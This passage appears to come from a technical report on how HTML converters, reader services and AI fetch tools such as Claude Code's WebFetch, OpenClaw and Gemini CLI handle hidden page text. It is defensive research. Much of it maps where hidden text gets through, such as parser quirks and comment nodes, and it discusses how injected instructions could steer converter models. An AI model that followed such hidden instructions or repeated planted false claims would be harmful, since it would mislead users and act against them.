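The visitor would see "VAT", and the model would receive `*[VAT]: Delivery is free` on the last line of the page. Someone could plant an instruction there without using any CSS. A filter that looked only for hidden elements would miss it, because the abbreviation itself is visible.

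### Inline display rules in Inscriptis

Inscriptis reads some CSS without using a browser. It is designed to preserve the arrangement of text on the page, including nested tables, for programs that extract information from it. It has to track each element's `display` value, which can be `none`, because that value determines whether the element starts a new line.

For each element, Inscriptis starts with a built-in profile of the tag, much like a browser's default stylesheet. It then applies the element's own attributes and compares the result with the parent, as Code Climate's *src/inscriptis/model/html\_document\_state.py* shows. If the parent has `display: none`, the child gets it too, whatever its own style, which gives the same result as a browser. The method that writes an element's text writes nothing when `display` is `none`, so item E disappears.

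Inscriptis keeps the other paragraphs. Code Climate's copy of *src/inscriptis/model/attribute.py* lists `style`, `align` and `valign` as the attributes that affect the output by default. The list does not include `hidden`, so Inscriptis keeps item G. Within `style`, its parser has functions for `display`, white space, margins, left padding and alignment, and ignores any property without a function. It has none for visibility, colour, opacity or font size, so H, I and J stay. F also stays because Inscriptis does not read stylesheets, either in the page or in separate files.

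The parser sometimes reads even `display` differently from a browser. It converts the style to lower case, splits it at the semicolons and trims the spaces, so it handles most variations in spelling. But it recognises only the exact value `none`, and once it has recorded `none` for an element, it ignores any later `display` value.

| Inline style | Does a browser show the text? | Does Inscriptis print it? |
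|---|---|---|
| `display:none` | No | No |
| `DISPLAY: NONE` | No | No |
| `display:none !important` | No | Yes |
| `display:none; display:block` | Yes | No |
| `visibility:hidden` | No | Yes |

The third row matters most for hidden text. Ordinary stylesheets often use `!important`, and here it doesn't change what a visitor sees. But Inscriptis parses the value as "none !important", which it doesn't recognise, so it treats the element as ordinary inline text.

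Comments may open another gap. Inscriptis uses the lxml library, which stores the text after a comment as part of the comment's node. Inscriptis can't skip comment nodes completely or it would lose visible text, so its tree walk, in the code of Inscriptis, ignores the comment and writes what follows. Consider a hidden paragraph that begins with a comment:

```html
<p style="display:none"><!-- note -->Delivery is free</p>
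```

The walk sends "Delivery is free" directly to the canvas, the object that collects the output, and bypasses the method that tests for `display: none`. The sentence therefore appears in the output unless the canvas makes the same test.

html2text contains a CSS reader too, and uses it for something else. It has a mode for documents exported from Google Docs, off by default. In this mode it combines an element's inline style with the parent's style and with rules from the page's `style` elements, in order to recognise bold and italic type, fixed-width fonts and nested lists. It can even leave out crossed-out text. It doesn't test `display`. So html2text can read rules in a `style` element but not the property that hides item F, while Inscriptis can read the property but not the rules. Both would still print F if the shop moved its rule from `shop.css` into the page.

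### Adding a rule for hidden elements

Developers can extend most of these libraries to drop hidden elements, but the obvious method sometimes fails. Turndown has a `remove` function that accepts a tag name or a test, and a developer might use it to remove everything with a `hidden` attribute. It would work on a `div` or a `span`. It would not work on item G, because Turndown uses the first rule that matches, and its standard Markdown rules come before the removal rules. The rule for paragraphs matches first and prints the text. The same applies to headings, lists and links. The documentation advises developers to add a rule of their own in such cases, since added rules come before the standard ones:

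```js
turndownService.addRule('hidden', {
  filter: function (node) { return node.hasAttribute('hidden') },
  replacement: function () { return '' }
})
```

In html-to-text, a developer can assign the format `skip` to a selector such as `[hidden]`. This works on paragraphs because the package gives priority to the more specific selector.

html2text makes it harder. A developer can supply a function that runs at every tag and cancels the normal handling, but cancelling a tag removes only its Markdown, and the text inside still arrives separately. The function would have to raise the `quiet` counter at the hidden element's opening tag and lower it at the closing tag. Closing tags have no attributes, so the function also needs its own record of which `</p>` belongs to the hidden paragraph.

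With markdownify or `get_text`, the simplest approach is to delete the hidden elements from the Beautiful Soup tree before converting it. In Inscriptis, developers can change the profile to hide every element with a given tag, and the documentation shows how to drop all forms this way. This cannot remove item G alone, because G and the visible sentence are both in paragraphs. The methods for the other libraries can remove G, and they can also remove E and H with a suitable test of the `style` attribute. None of them can identify F without the shop's stylesheet.

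### The example page in four converters

The table shows the result for each library with its default settings and the whole page as input. These results come from reading code and documentation, not from running the libraries. The Beautiful Soup column assumes Python's built-in parser.

| Item | html2text 2025.4.15 | Beautiful Soup `get_text`, 4.9.0 or later | Turndown 7.2.0 | Inscriptis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
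| A, HTML comment | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |
| B, JSON block | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| C, page description | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |
| D, `noscript` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, perhaps with its tags | Very likely keeps it |
| E, inline `display:none` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| F, rule in `shop.css` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
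| G, `hidden` attribute | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| H, inline `visibility:hidden` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| I, white type | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| J, one-pixel type | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| K, `alt` text | Keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |

Turndown keeps nine of the eleven copies. html2text, markdownify, MarkItDown and html-to-text all keep the same eight, `get_text` keeps seven and Inscriptis keeps six. Readability's plain text contains only copies F, I and J.

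The difficulty of CSS does not explain all of this gap. Detecting item G takes only one attribute test, which Readability performs and these four libraries do not. Omitting the test is defensible in a general converter, since a developer may want the contents of a closed menu or a collapsed answer. But whoever builds the fetch tool then has to decide whether to remove such content, and may not know that they need to make that decision.

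### What the code leaves open

These results describe a library on its own. A product may use it with other settings, which can't be determined from the library's name in the product's list of components. For example, with the LM Studio plugin's extra line, Turndown drops items B and D and prints seven copies instead of nine. A developer can also turn off images, which removes K, or add a rule for hidden elements.

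Even when the converter's code is the same, earlier steps can matter more than its settings. If a fetch tool runs Readability first and gives Turndown the resulting HTML, Readability has already removed items D, E, G and H. If the tool loads the page in a headless browser and deletes every element whose computed `display` is `none`, that step also removes item F before Turndown runs. Loading the page in a browser can also add hidden text, because the page's scripts may insert text that was not in the HTML the server sent.

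The version a product uses is also uncertain. pepy.tech's *markdownify*, which counts downloads, lists 1.2.4, from 18 November 2026, as the latest release. That version made up 10.9% of the quarter's downloads and 1.2.3 made up 48.6%, while 0.14.1 still had about 10 million. All of these are later than 0.12.0 and should leave out scripts, but a product that has not updated its components for several years might still include them. Some projects also copy a library's code into their own. Crawl4AI, a web crawler for AI applications, has its own copy of html2text, part of which appears on Hugging Face. A fix to the original therefore reaches Crawl4AI's users only if its developers copy the fix too.

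## What hosted reader services document and return

A reader service makes many of these choices for its users, including whether to start a browser, how long to let scripts run, what to delete and which converter to use. It may also block advertisements and cookie notices, or get around a site's defences against automated visitors.

Many services also keep copies of pages. Jina Reader stores a page for an hour, and Firecrawl by default returns any copy less than two days old. An assistant may therefore read a sentence that the site has since deleted and the user can no longer see. A filter for hidden elements would not remove the sentence, because it was visible when the service saved the page.

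### Getting computed style out of a browser

A service that runs a browser can detect that item F is hidden, which no library in the previous two sections can do alone. After the browser downloads `shop.css` and applies the cascade, item F has a computed `display` of `none` and no box in the layout.

Item F is still in the DOM at this point. If the service now copies the page out as HTML, it gets `<p class="old-offer">Delivery is free (F)</p>`, just as the shop's server sent it. Computed styles are not part of HTML, so they are lost when the browser closes the page. To drop item F, the service has to query the styles while the page is open, for example with a short script:

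```js
for (const el of document.querySelectorAll('body *')) {
  if (getComputedStyle(el).display === 'none') el.remove()
}
```

This removes items E, F and G from the example page, along with the script and `noscript` elements. It leaves H, I and J, which need checks of visibility, colour and font size.

The script has to test containers as well as paragraphs, because elements do not inherit `display`. A paragraph inside a hidden `div` is not rendered, but its own computed `display` value is usually `block`, so a script that tested only paragraphs would keep it.

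Whether an element is hidden also depends on when the service checks and how wide its browser window is. Many sites hide a menu on narrow screens and show it on wide ones, or hide the whole page until it finishes loading.

servo-fetch, a fetch tool with the Servo browser engine built in, has a script that queries computed style. It looks for signs of hiding that the tool's accessibility data lacks, including zero opacity and clipping. The script first saves its own references to `getComputedStyle` and other browser functions, because a page's scripts can replace them. A hostile page could otherwise supply a version that reports every element as visible.

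### Jina Reader

Jina AI's Jina Reader returns a web page as Markdown when a user puts `https://r.jina.ai/` in front of the page's address. According to Jina AI's *Reader-LM*, the original pipeline of April 2024 used headless Chrome to fetch the page, Readability to extract the article, and regular expressions and Turndown to produce the Markdown.

Jina AI's *Reader*, the documentation in the service's public code repository, says the service now loads pages with either headless Chrome or a version of curl, a download program that runs no JavaScript. By default the service combines the two and prefers curl when it can. Elastic's *Jina Reader* says the service renders pages "exactly as a browser would", but this applies only to pages loaded through Chrome. A page loaded through curl has no computed styles to query.

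Even with Chrome, the default output ignores them. An older public version of Reader's browser code copies the DOM inside the open page and runs Readability on the copy. It also saves the page's HTML, `innerText` and description. It never calls `getComputedStyle`, which would not help on the copy anyway because the browser has not laid it out. Item F therefore comes out as ordinary text.

Reader's `x-detach-invisibles` setting changes this by removing elements with "eventual `display:none`" before the service saves the page. "Eventual" presumably means the computed value, since the setting forces Reader to use Chrome. The setting also turns off caching. Both make requests slower, which may be why the setting is off by default.

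The output format matters as much. The default format runs the page through Readability, while `markdown` converts the whole page. The `text` format returns the browser's `innerText`, which omits items E to H but also loses the Markdown for headings and links. The results below follow from the documentation and from how Readability and `innerText` work, and assume that Chrome loads the page.

| Item | Default | `markdown` | `markdown` with `x-detach-invisibles` | `text` |
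|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, inline `display:none` | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| F, rule in `shop.css` | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| G, `hidden` attribute | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| H, inline `visibility:hidden` | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| I, white type | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| J, one-pixel type | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
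| K, `alt` text | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

Adding `x-detach-invisibles` to the default format would leave only I, J and K. The `text` format fails in one case, when the page's `body` itself has `display: none` as the service reads it. Under the HTML standard, the browser then returns `textContent` instead, which includes all the hidden text.

Several other settings affect the copies, though Jina AI describes them as ways to control format, cost or speed:

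- `frontmatter` output puts the page description above the text, so it includes item C. The default header has only a title and an address.
- `x-retain-images: none` removes images and their `alt` text, including item K.
- `x-with-generated-alt` has a vision model write captions for images that lack `alt` text, which adds words that are nowhere in the HTML.
- `x-respond-timing: visible-content` returns the page as soon as it has readable content. Despite the name, it controls timing and does not test visibility.

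Reader also has a search service that fetches the top five results for a query and converts each the same way, so hidden text can come from pages the user never chose to open.

The repository is the open branch of the hosted service's code. Jina AI resynced the two in April 2026, except for the hosted service's storage layer. Anyone can run the open version locally and send it a page like the example to see how it behaves, but the hosted service may have changed since then.

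### Firecrawl

Firecrawl is a hosted service that turns pages into Markdown, HTML, screenshots or structured data. It can click, scroll, type and run JavaScript on a page before collecting the content. These actions need a browser, but simpler requests may not use one. By default, Firecrawl blocks advertisements and cookie pop-ups.

Firecrawl's *Scrape*, the reference page for its main function, describes two filters. `onlyMainContent`, on by default, uses fixed rules to remove headers, navigation, footers and similar areas from the HTML before conversion. `onlyCleanContent`, off by default, uses a language model to remove leftovers such as newsletter sign-ups from the finished Markdown. The page lists no option for hidden elements.

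Firecrawl's feature for tracking changes to a site has a `visibility` field, which records how Firecrawl found the page's address, not whether text on the page is hidden. Its values are `visible` and `hidden`. `hidden` means that Firecrawl had the address from an earlier crawl and did not find it through a link or site map.

The code of crawlex, a separate web crawler with an HTML cleaner adapted from Firecrawl's open-source one, shows the order of the cleaning steps. It first parses the HTML and deletes `head`, `meta`, `noscript`, `style` and `script` elements. Next it deletes whatever the user has asked to exclude. If the main-content option is on, it then deletes elements on a list of non-main tags, except some that contain other material.

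The cleaner therefore receives HTML without the browser's computed styles, and it deletes the page's own style rules early on. These steps remove items B, C and D from the example page. Nothing in these steps suggests that E to J would be removed, and K should also remain because Firecrawl's documentation describes image references as part of the Markdown.

Firecrawl returns the page description (item C) in a separate `metadata` field, which a fetch tool may or may not pass on to the model.

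Firecrawl's developers may handle hidden elements elsewhere. Their package *html extractor* drops scripts, comments and hidden elements, then scores what is left to find the main content. The description does not define "hidden", which could mean anything from a `hidden` attribute to a list of class names. It is also unclear whether the hosted service runs the package.

Users can change what Firecrawl keeps by naming tags to include, naming tags to exclude, or turning off `onlyMainContent`. Firecrawl applies the tag choices to the original page, not to the main-content filter's output. As in Inscriptis, a tag name alone cannot single out item G. Turning off `onlyMainContent` brings back the sidebars and footers, including any hidden text in them. The filter was off by default in the first version of the interface, and Firecrawl's *migrating from v0* tells developers whose code relied on that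 default to turn the filter off explicitly, so some upgraded programs will still convert whole pages.

The third way is for developers to supply the visibility test themselves. Firecrawl accepts JavaScript to run on the page before it collects the content, so developers could send the short script shown earlier to remove items E, F and G. The documentation recommends a separate function for complex interactions, but this script needs only one step. Developers can also request the unmodified HTML and filter it afterwards, although that would again miss item F.

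### A setting that does the reverse

LlamaParse, a document-parsing service from the company LlamaIndex, has an option called `make_all_elements_visible` for users who want the hidden text. LlamaIndex's *HTML Options* explains that it forces hidden elements to be visible so that content hidden by CSS or JavaScript "is still extracted". This suggests that LlamaParse leaves out at least some of that content by default.

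The option makes sense for a help page with collapsed answers, but it cannot distinguish those answers from the old offer in item F, so it makes both visible. A later check of computed styles would then not detect that the offer had been hidden.

### Conversion on the website's side

Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of their owners, can convert a page's HTML to Markdown before it reaches the fetch tool. It does this in its own network if the site's owner has turned on a feature called Markdown for Agents and the tool sends the header `Accept: text/markdown`.

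This saves the tool from downloading and converting a large HTML file. But the tool does not receive the tags, attributes or stylesheet links, so it cannot run its own hidden-text filter unless it requests the page again as HTML. Finding out how Cloudflare's converter treats items E to J would require testing it on a page like the example.

### Language models as converters

The converters described so far follow fixed rules. Language models can also convert HTML, and two small models do it in very different ways.

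Jina AI's ReaderLM-v2 writes the Markdown itself. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes how ReaderLM-v2's developers treated conversion as translation from HTML to Markdown. They started from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, extended the length of text it could read to 512,000 tokens (pieces of words), then trained it on examples and on preferences between outputs. The recommended setup still gives the model the full HTML and has it generate the whole text in one pass.

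The model can therefore read the characters `style="display:none"` next to item E. In principle it could leave the item out, and it could connect the shop's rule for `.old-offer` to item F if that rule were in the page, but no step in the process forces it to do either. The model's input also depends on the surrounding program. FlexRAG, a toolkit for retrieving documents, can remove scripts, styles, comments and `meta` tags before the model reads the page, but by default it does not, so all eleven copies reach the model.

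MinerU-HTML, whose method Liu and colleagues call Dripper, uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters to choose which parts of the page to keep. It works as follows:

1. A program deletes `style`, `script`, `header`, `aside` and similar elements, and every attribute except `class` and `id`.
2. It divides the page into numbered blocks and makes two matching versions, a compressed one for the model and a fuller one for the output.
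3. The model labels each block as main content or other. The software restricts its output to a fixed format, such as `1main2other`.
4. The program collects the fuller version of every block with the label "main" and converts it to Markdown.

In the paper's notation, a page is a sequence of blocks x₁ to xₙ with matching output blocks m₁ to mₙ. The model predicts a label ŷᵢ of 1 or 0 for each block, and the extracted content is C = {mᵢ : ŷᵢ = 1}. The model cannot add or change text, because everything in C comes from the page.

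The first step shortens the input from an average of 44,590 tokens to 6,960. It also removes the `style` and `hidden` attributes from items E, G, H, I and J, so the model receives them as plain paragraphs with no sign that they were hidden. Item F, the hardest for the rule-based converters, keeps its class, so the name `old-offer` is the only clue left in any of these paragraphs.

The program combines short inline elements with the text around them and treats each table or list as one block, so a hidden phrase inside a visible paragraph, or a hidden row in a price table, gets the same label as its surroundings. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that falls back on Trafilatura when a page is too long for the model. In that case, Trafilatura's rules apply to any hidden sentences on the page.

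### Instructions that reach the converter

When the converter is a language model, an injected instruction can reach two models, first the converter and then the assistant. Suppose item F contained an instruction to leave out the delivery charge. Turndown would copy the instruction without acting on it. ReaderLM-v2 might copy it, drop it as clutter, or follow it and omit "Delivery costs £5." In the last case, the assistant would receive a page with the price missing and no suspicious text, so a defence that looked for instructions in the converted page would find none.

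MinerU-HTML is more constrained, since an instruction in the page could at most influence which blocks it labels as main content. That could still remove the visible price, but it could not add a false price that appears nowhere on the page. If the model labels the instruction itself as main content, the assistant receives it word for word.

The same concern applies to Firecrawl's `onlyCleanContent`, whose model reads the Markdown after conversion has removed the HTML tags. The model might remove a hidden instruction because it looks out of place in the article, or it might follow the instruction. Firecrawl describes the feature as a way to remove leftover boilerplate and makes no claim about hidden text. When the Markdown is too long for the model, the service skips this step and returns the original text with a warning, so developers could not rely on it as a filter.

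These are possibilities, since the published comparisons of MinerU-HTML and ReaderLM-v2 measure how well they find the main text, not whether they obey instructions in it. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) ran 13 extraction systems on 1,497 pages and scored the word overlap between each system's output and a reference text, from 0 to 1. MinerU-HTML scored 0.827 and took about 1.6 seconds per page on a data-centre graphics processor. ReaderLM-v2 scored 0.741 and took 10.4 seconds. Trafilatura, which uses rules instead of a model, scored 0.791 and took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary computer. This helps explain why a service that converts pages while a user waits might prefer rules.

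Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap on their own set of 7,809 pages, where MinerU-HTML scored 0.878 and ReaderLM-v2 scored 0.228. They used different pages and compared sequences of five words instead of single words, which penalizes a model more for rewriting or repeating text. They also developed one of the two systems. Neither set of scores measures how often ReaderLM-v2 leaves out a hidden sentence.

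Like any benchmark annotated from HTML source, Foley's reference texts may contain hidden text. A language model drafted them after being told to include only content "visible in the HTML DOM", which would cover item F. Later checks also compared the text with the HTML source.

Part of Foley's method could be used to test directly whether converters pass on or follow hidden instructions. Each page comes with one list of short phrases that a correct extraction must contain and another of phrases that it must not. A researcher could hide an instruction on a page, put it on the second list and the visible price on the first, and run the page through each converter. If the instruction appeared in the output, the converter had passed it on. If the price was missing, but appeared when the researcher replaced the instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length, the converter had probably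 followed the instruction.

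## What is documented about assistants' own fetch tools

An assistant's built-in fetch tool combines a request and a converter with other steps, such as an article extractor or a second language model. Outsiders can reconstruct at least some of these steps for six such tools. OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, Gemini CLI and the reference fetch server for the Model Context Protocol are open source. Claude Code is closed source, but it runs on the user's computer, where a developer has inspected it. The Claude API's web fetch tool runs on Anthropic's servers, so the only evidence is its documentation and the text it returns.

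### Claude Code's WebFetch

Claude Code is Anthropic's assistant for programmers, and WebFetch is its tool for reading a page at a known address. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, described what the tool did when he watched it run. Claude gives it an address and a question about the page, and WebFetch then works as follows:

1. It changes `http` to `https`, removes any login details from the address and asks an Anthropic server whether it may fetch from that site.
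2. It downloads up to about 10 MB. It follows redirects within the same site, but reports a redirect to another site back to Claude.
3. It converts HTML to Markdown with Turndown and cuts the result to 100 KB.
4. It sends the Markdown and the question to a smaller model, at that time Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude receives that model's answer.

WebFetch doesn't run a page's scripts, so it can't detect that item F is hidden. When Saxton tried it on the travel site Skyscanner for *The limits of Claude's web access* (2026), it returned a heading and an empty shell.

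Shilkov names Turndown but not its settings. With the defaults, nine of the eleven copies on the example page would reach the smaller model, along with the CSS from any `style` element. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic uses the defaults. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Raw* mentions a short HTML page whose CSS "choked" Claude Code. Turndown discards `style` attributes along with the tags, so the CSS probably came from `style` elements.

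Some pages bypass Turndown. According to Anthropic, WebFetch requests Markdown from servers in preference to HTML, and Shilkov found that plain text goes through without conversion. When a site supplies its own Markdown, as Cloudflare's customers can, the site's software has already kept or removed any hidden elements. Browsers request HTML, so the user and the assistant may receive different text from the same address.

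### A second model between the page and Claude

The smaller model gets a short prompt. In Shilkov's copy, the prompt starts with the page, between two lines of hyphens, followed by Claude's question and then instructions to answer concisely from the page alone, keep quotations under 125 characters, and reword everything outside quotation marks.

Shilkov suggests that Anthropic chose this design to save money, avoid copyright trouble and resist prompt injection, though he calls this speculation. He also writes that the model is instructed not to obey commands in the page, but the prompt text he reproduces contains no such instruction. It requires answers "based only on the content above", which limits where the model gets its facts. A model could follow that rule and still treat a command in the page as part of its task.

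The protection comes mainly from keeping the page away from the main Claude model, which can edit files and run commands in Claude Code. An instruction in item F would work only if the smaller model repeated it or acted on it, and Claude then followed what appeared in the answer. The smaller model's rewording might also disrupt an instruction that depended on exact phrasing.

Anthropic counts this step as a security measure. In an earlier version of its security page, Anthropic explained that a separate context window was used "to avoid injecting potentially malicious prompts". The current version still lists the separate call among the safeguards against prompt injection, but describes only what the call does. It also warns that no system is completely immune.

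A second model offers much less protection against false statements. Suppose Claude asks what the shop charges for delivery. The smaller model reads "Delivery costs £5." once and "Delivery is free" up to nine times. It might report the contradiction, but it might also answer that delivery is free. Claude would then have no sign that the page contained another price, or that the claim appeared repeatedly with letters after it.

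Anthropic has since changed this step for some users. Those who sign in with a claude.ai account and have version 2.1.287 or later can get a subagent, a separate model instance with its own task. Claude sends the subagent the address and the question, and the subagent calls WebFetch, reads the page and returns an answer. It runs on the current Haiku model by default, or on the main conversation's model if it can't use that one, for example because an employer has excluded it.

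The subagent can call at least one tool, WebFetch itself, whereas the model in Shilkov's account only returned text. Someone could therefore hide an instruction in a page to try to make the subagent open another page. The user's permission rules still apply to those requests. The subagent also starts with only the address and the question, so it has little private information to leak.

### What the answer can lose

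In documentation for an earlier release, Anthropic called WebFetch "lossy by design". For example, it noted that an answer saying a page doesn't mention something may only mean that Claude's question didn't ask about it. In the same document, Anthropic said that before version 2.1.212, an overload error from the service running the smaller model could reach Claude as if it were the page's content.

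In his September tests, Saxton found that every figure in an answer about a short pricing page matched the page. He would not rely on the tool for long, dense material, because Claude can't tell a faithful summary from a mistaken one. He suggests asking for the exact sentence behind each figure and then searching the page for it. This would often fail with the prompt Shilkov recorded, because its 125-character limit on quotes allows only about 20 words, and many sentences in contracts or terms of sale are longer.

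A user can press Ctrl+O in the terminal to read Claude's question and the answer. This helps when the question was too narrow, but it doesn't show the page, so a false price from item F would look like any other price.

The fetch tool in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, also keeps the full page text out of the main agent's context by default. It gives the converted page to an "analyst agent" instead. A developer who needs the whole page can choose a mode that returns Markdown.

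When its fetch tool fails, an agent with shell access may fetch the raw page with a program such as curl, which skips both the conversion and the separate model call.

### The Claude API's web fetch tool

Developers who build their own products on Claude can use a different tool. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's servers retrieve the page and return its full text to Claude, rather than a second model's answer about it. The text is marked as plain text inside a document block. The tool doesn't support sites that build their pages with JavaScript. If it can't retrieve the page, it returns an error code, and Anthropic doesn't describe a fallback extraction method.

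Anthropic doesn't name the converter, but Agent Ecosystem Testing called the tool through the API and analysed the returned text in Python, without asking Claude to describe it. None of the returned text contained CSS, but it did include menus, image links and product listings. On a short HTML page, these and other clutter filled 81% of the text before the first heading. An article extractor would normally have dropped most of this, so the tool probably converts whole pages after removing `style` elements.

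The pages in these tests had no hidden text added to them, so the results are at best indirect evidence about items E to J. Websites often hide menus until a visitor opens them, so a tool that keeps menus may well keep hidden text too. But the results don't show whether the menus were open or closed.

The tests also recorded where the text stopped. A developer can set a limit with `max_content_tokens`, and a setting of 5,000 returned 17,186 characters. That would be about 4,300 tokens, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 2,500 tokens for a 10 kB page, or roughly four characters per token. Agent Ecosystem Testing treats the result as far from the limit, although the setting counts tokens. With no limit set, one page broke off in the middle of a word at 20,696 characters, which suggests a default limit that Anthropic doesn't document. It is probably not a fixed number of characters, because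 another page came back with 25,925.

A newer version of the tool lets Claude write and run code that filters the text before it enters the model's context. This saves tokens, but it would remove hidden text only by chance. For example, code that kept only lines containing the word "delivery" would drop a hidden instruction that didn't use the word, but it would keep the visible price and every false copy that had survived conversion.

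Anthropic's main documented safeguard is that the tool can fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, including in earlier search and fetch results. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, explains that this blocks a common attack in which an injected instruction tells the model to add private data to a URL and open it. The rule doesn't distinguish between visible and hidden links, so if conversion keeps a hidden link's URL, Claude may fetch it.

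### OpenClaw's order of operations

OpenClaw is an AI agent that users run themselves. Its `web_fetch` tool, described in OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, starts with a plain GET request. The request has a Chrome-like User-Agent header, but the tool doesn't use a browser or run scripts. By default, it downloads at most 750,000 bytes and truncates longer responses before parsing the HTML.

OpenClaw's fetch tool then runs Readability, which OpenClaw's *Web Readability plugin* lists as part of the standard installation. It returns up to 20,000 characters of Markdown or plain text. An earlier OpenClaw page gives larger defaults of 2,000,000 bytes and 50,000 characters, so an older installation may pass on hidden text from further down a long page.

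If Readability fails, OpenClaw tries again through an outside provider, such as Firecrawl, if one is available. This probably happens most with pages whose text appears only after scripts run. If a user has turned Readability off, OpenClaw goes straight to the provider, and if there isn't one, it returns an error instead of the unprocessed page.

The documentation does not list every extraction path. veganmosfet's *BrokenClaw Part 4* includes the full record of one fetch from March 2026. The page had only 58 characters of text, and the extractor field contained `raw-html` instead of Readability or Firecrawl. That release could evidently use the HTML without either of them.

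### How a fallback changes the hidden text

OpenClaw also has a hidden-text filter, which has reported gaps. Readability drops items E, G and H from the example page, but Firecrawl would probably keep them. If Readability failed and OpenClaw used Firecrawl instead, three more false copies would probably reach the model unless the filter removed them.

Firecrawl may run the page's scripts or return a saved copy, so its text can differ from OpenClaw's first download in other ways. Someone testing OpenClaw with a simple page could therefore see it drop item E, and later get the same kind of hidden paragraph from a page that needed the Firecrawl fallback.

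The person who writes a page has some influence over this, because its HTML helps determine whether Readability succeeds. The user's plugins matter too, so two people can ask about the same page and get different hidden text. In the earlier version, Firecrawl came with OpenClaw but needed an API key. The current documentation describes it as an installed plugin that can work without a key.

### The notice around untrusted text

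OpenClaw puts the page's text in the main model's context, surrounded by a warning, without having a second model summarise it. In the record published by veganmosfet, the warning includes a security notice that the text comes from an external, untrusted source and should not be treated as instructions. The notice lists requests the model should ignore, including requests to delete data, run system commands, reveal sensitive information or message other people.

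The page's text follows between an opening and a closing marker that share a 16-character identifier. The identifier is presumably random, so that a page can't forge the closing marker and make the rest of its text look as if it came from outside the block. Separate fields in the result record that the content is untrusted and that OpenClaw has wrapped it. The warning and markers added 771 characters to this page's 58 characters of text.

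The notice applies to the whole page, including hidden text. It doesn't indicate that a visitor would never see item F, because that information has usually been lost by this stage. The notice also deals mainly with commands. "Delivery is free" isn't a command, so a model could follow the notice completely and still repeat the false price.

### The MCP fetch server, Gemini CLI and ZeroClaw

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. Its reference fetch server, documented in *Fetch*, downloads a page and returns it as Markdown, 5,000 characters at a time by default. A model can request the next part by giving a starting position, so whether it receives a hidden sentence can depend on how much of the page it requests.

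The server's extractor depends on whether Node.js is installed on the computer. If it is, a library called ReadabiliPy runs Readability's JavaScript code. If not, the library uses a substitute written entirely in Python. The instructions recommend Node.js because its extractor is "more robust", but they don't compare how the two extractors treat hidden elements. The substitute may lack Readability's visibility test, in which case installing Node.js for an unrelated project would change which hidden paragraphs reach the model.

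The model can also set an option called `raw`, which skips the conversion. On the example page, the model would then receive all eleven copies, some with evidence that they were hidden, such as `display:none` next to item E. On a real page, however, the first 5,000 characters of HTML may contain little except metadata and scripts.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has a `web_fetch` tool that accepts up to 20 URLs per request. *Web fetch tool (`web_fetch`)*, a page in its documentation, says the tool first retrieves pages through the Gemini API's URL context feature and, if that fails, fetches them from the user's own computer. It then returns a written answer with sources. The user guide *Web search and fetch* instead says the tool puts a page "directly into the agent's context". This difference matters because a written answer is an extra barrier to hidden instructions only if the agent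 doesn't also read the page.

A code change reproduced on lobakmerak.netlify.app shows that the tool runs html-to-text on anything the server labels as HTML or doesn't label at all, although Google's documentation calls the fallback's content "raw". With that library's default settings, eight copies on the example page would remain in the converted text. The tool passes on other types of content unchanged. Some sites label their pages `application/xhtml+xml`, a stricter form of HTML that browsers display normally, and the tool would pass on the markup of those pages, including comments and metadata.

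ZeroClaw, an agent written in Rust, has a simpler tool. In the version of its code on git.polymech.info, the tool sends a GET request and runs no scripts. It deletes all `script`, `style`, `nav`, `header`, `footer`, `aside`, `noscript`, `form` and `button` elements, then converts the rest to plain text with the nanohtml2text library. The deletions remove items B and D. The tool doesn't check whether elements are visible, so items E to J very likely reach the model.

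ZeroClaw removes elements such as `aside` and `form` by searching the HTML for an opening tag and deleting everything up to the next matching closing tag. Because it doesn't build a DOM first, it can delete too little or too much. If one `aside` contains another, the deletion stops at the inner closing tag and the rest of the outer one stays. If a comment contains an opening `form` tag, the deletion starts there and continues to the next `</form>`, removing any visible text in between. Some older websites put the whole page inside a single form, and ZeroClaw would delete almost all of such a page.

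ZeroClaw can also use Firecrawl or Tavily, another hosted service, but only if the user selects one in the settings. It doesn't switch to them after a failure. When a page redirects, this version returns the new address as if it were the page's text, so the model has to make a second request.

| Tool | Request | Page scripts | Conversion and removals | If fetching or extraction fails | What the main model receives |
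|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code WebFetch | From the user's computer, with a preference for Markdown | Do not run | Turndown, settings unknown | Returns an error | Another model's answer, for most pages |
| Claude API web fetch | From Anthropic's servers | Do not run | Unnamed converter; tests found no CSS but many menus | Returns an error code | Plain text |
| OpenClaw `web_fetch` | Plain GET | Do not run | Readability | Tries an available provider, such as Firecrawl | Markdown or text inside a warning |
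| MCP fetch server | HTTP request from the server's computer | No browser described | Readability, or a Python substitute | Returns an error | Part of the page in Markdown, or raw content on request |
| Gemini CLI `web_fetch` | Through the Gemini API | Not documented | Not documented | Fetches locally and runs html-to-text on HTML | A written answer with sources |
| ZeroClaw `web_fetch` | Plain GET | Do not run | Deletes nine kinds of element, then nanohtml2text | Returns an error | Plain text |

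### What closed assistants leave undocumented

Anthropic documents many details of the API tool, including its error codes, domain rules and 250-character URL limit. The documentation doesn't explain which elements the tool removes before Claude reads a page, whether it loads stylesheets, or how it handles comments and `alt` text. For Claude Code, Anthropic says the separate model call applies to "most" pages, but its description of the tool doesn't list the exceptions.

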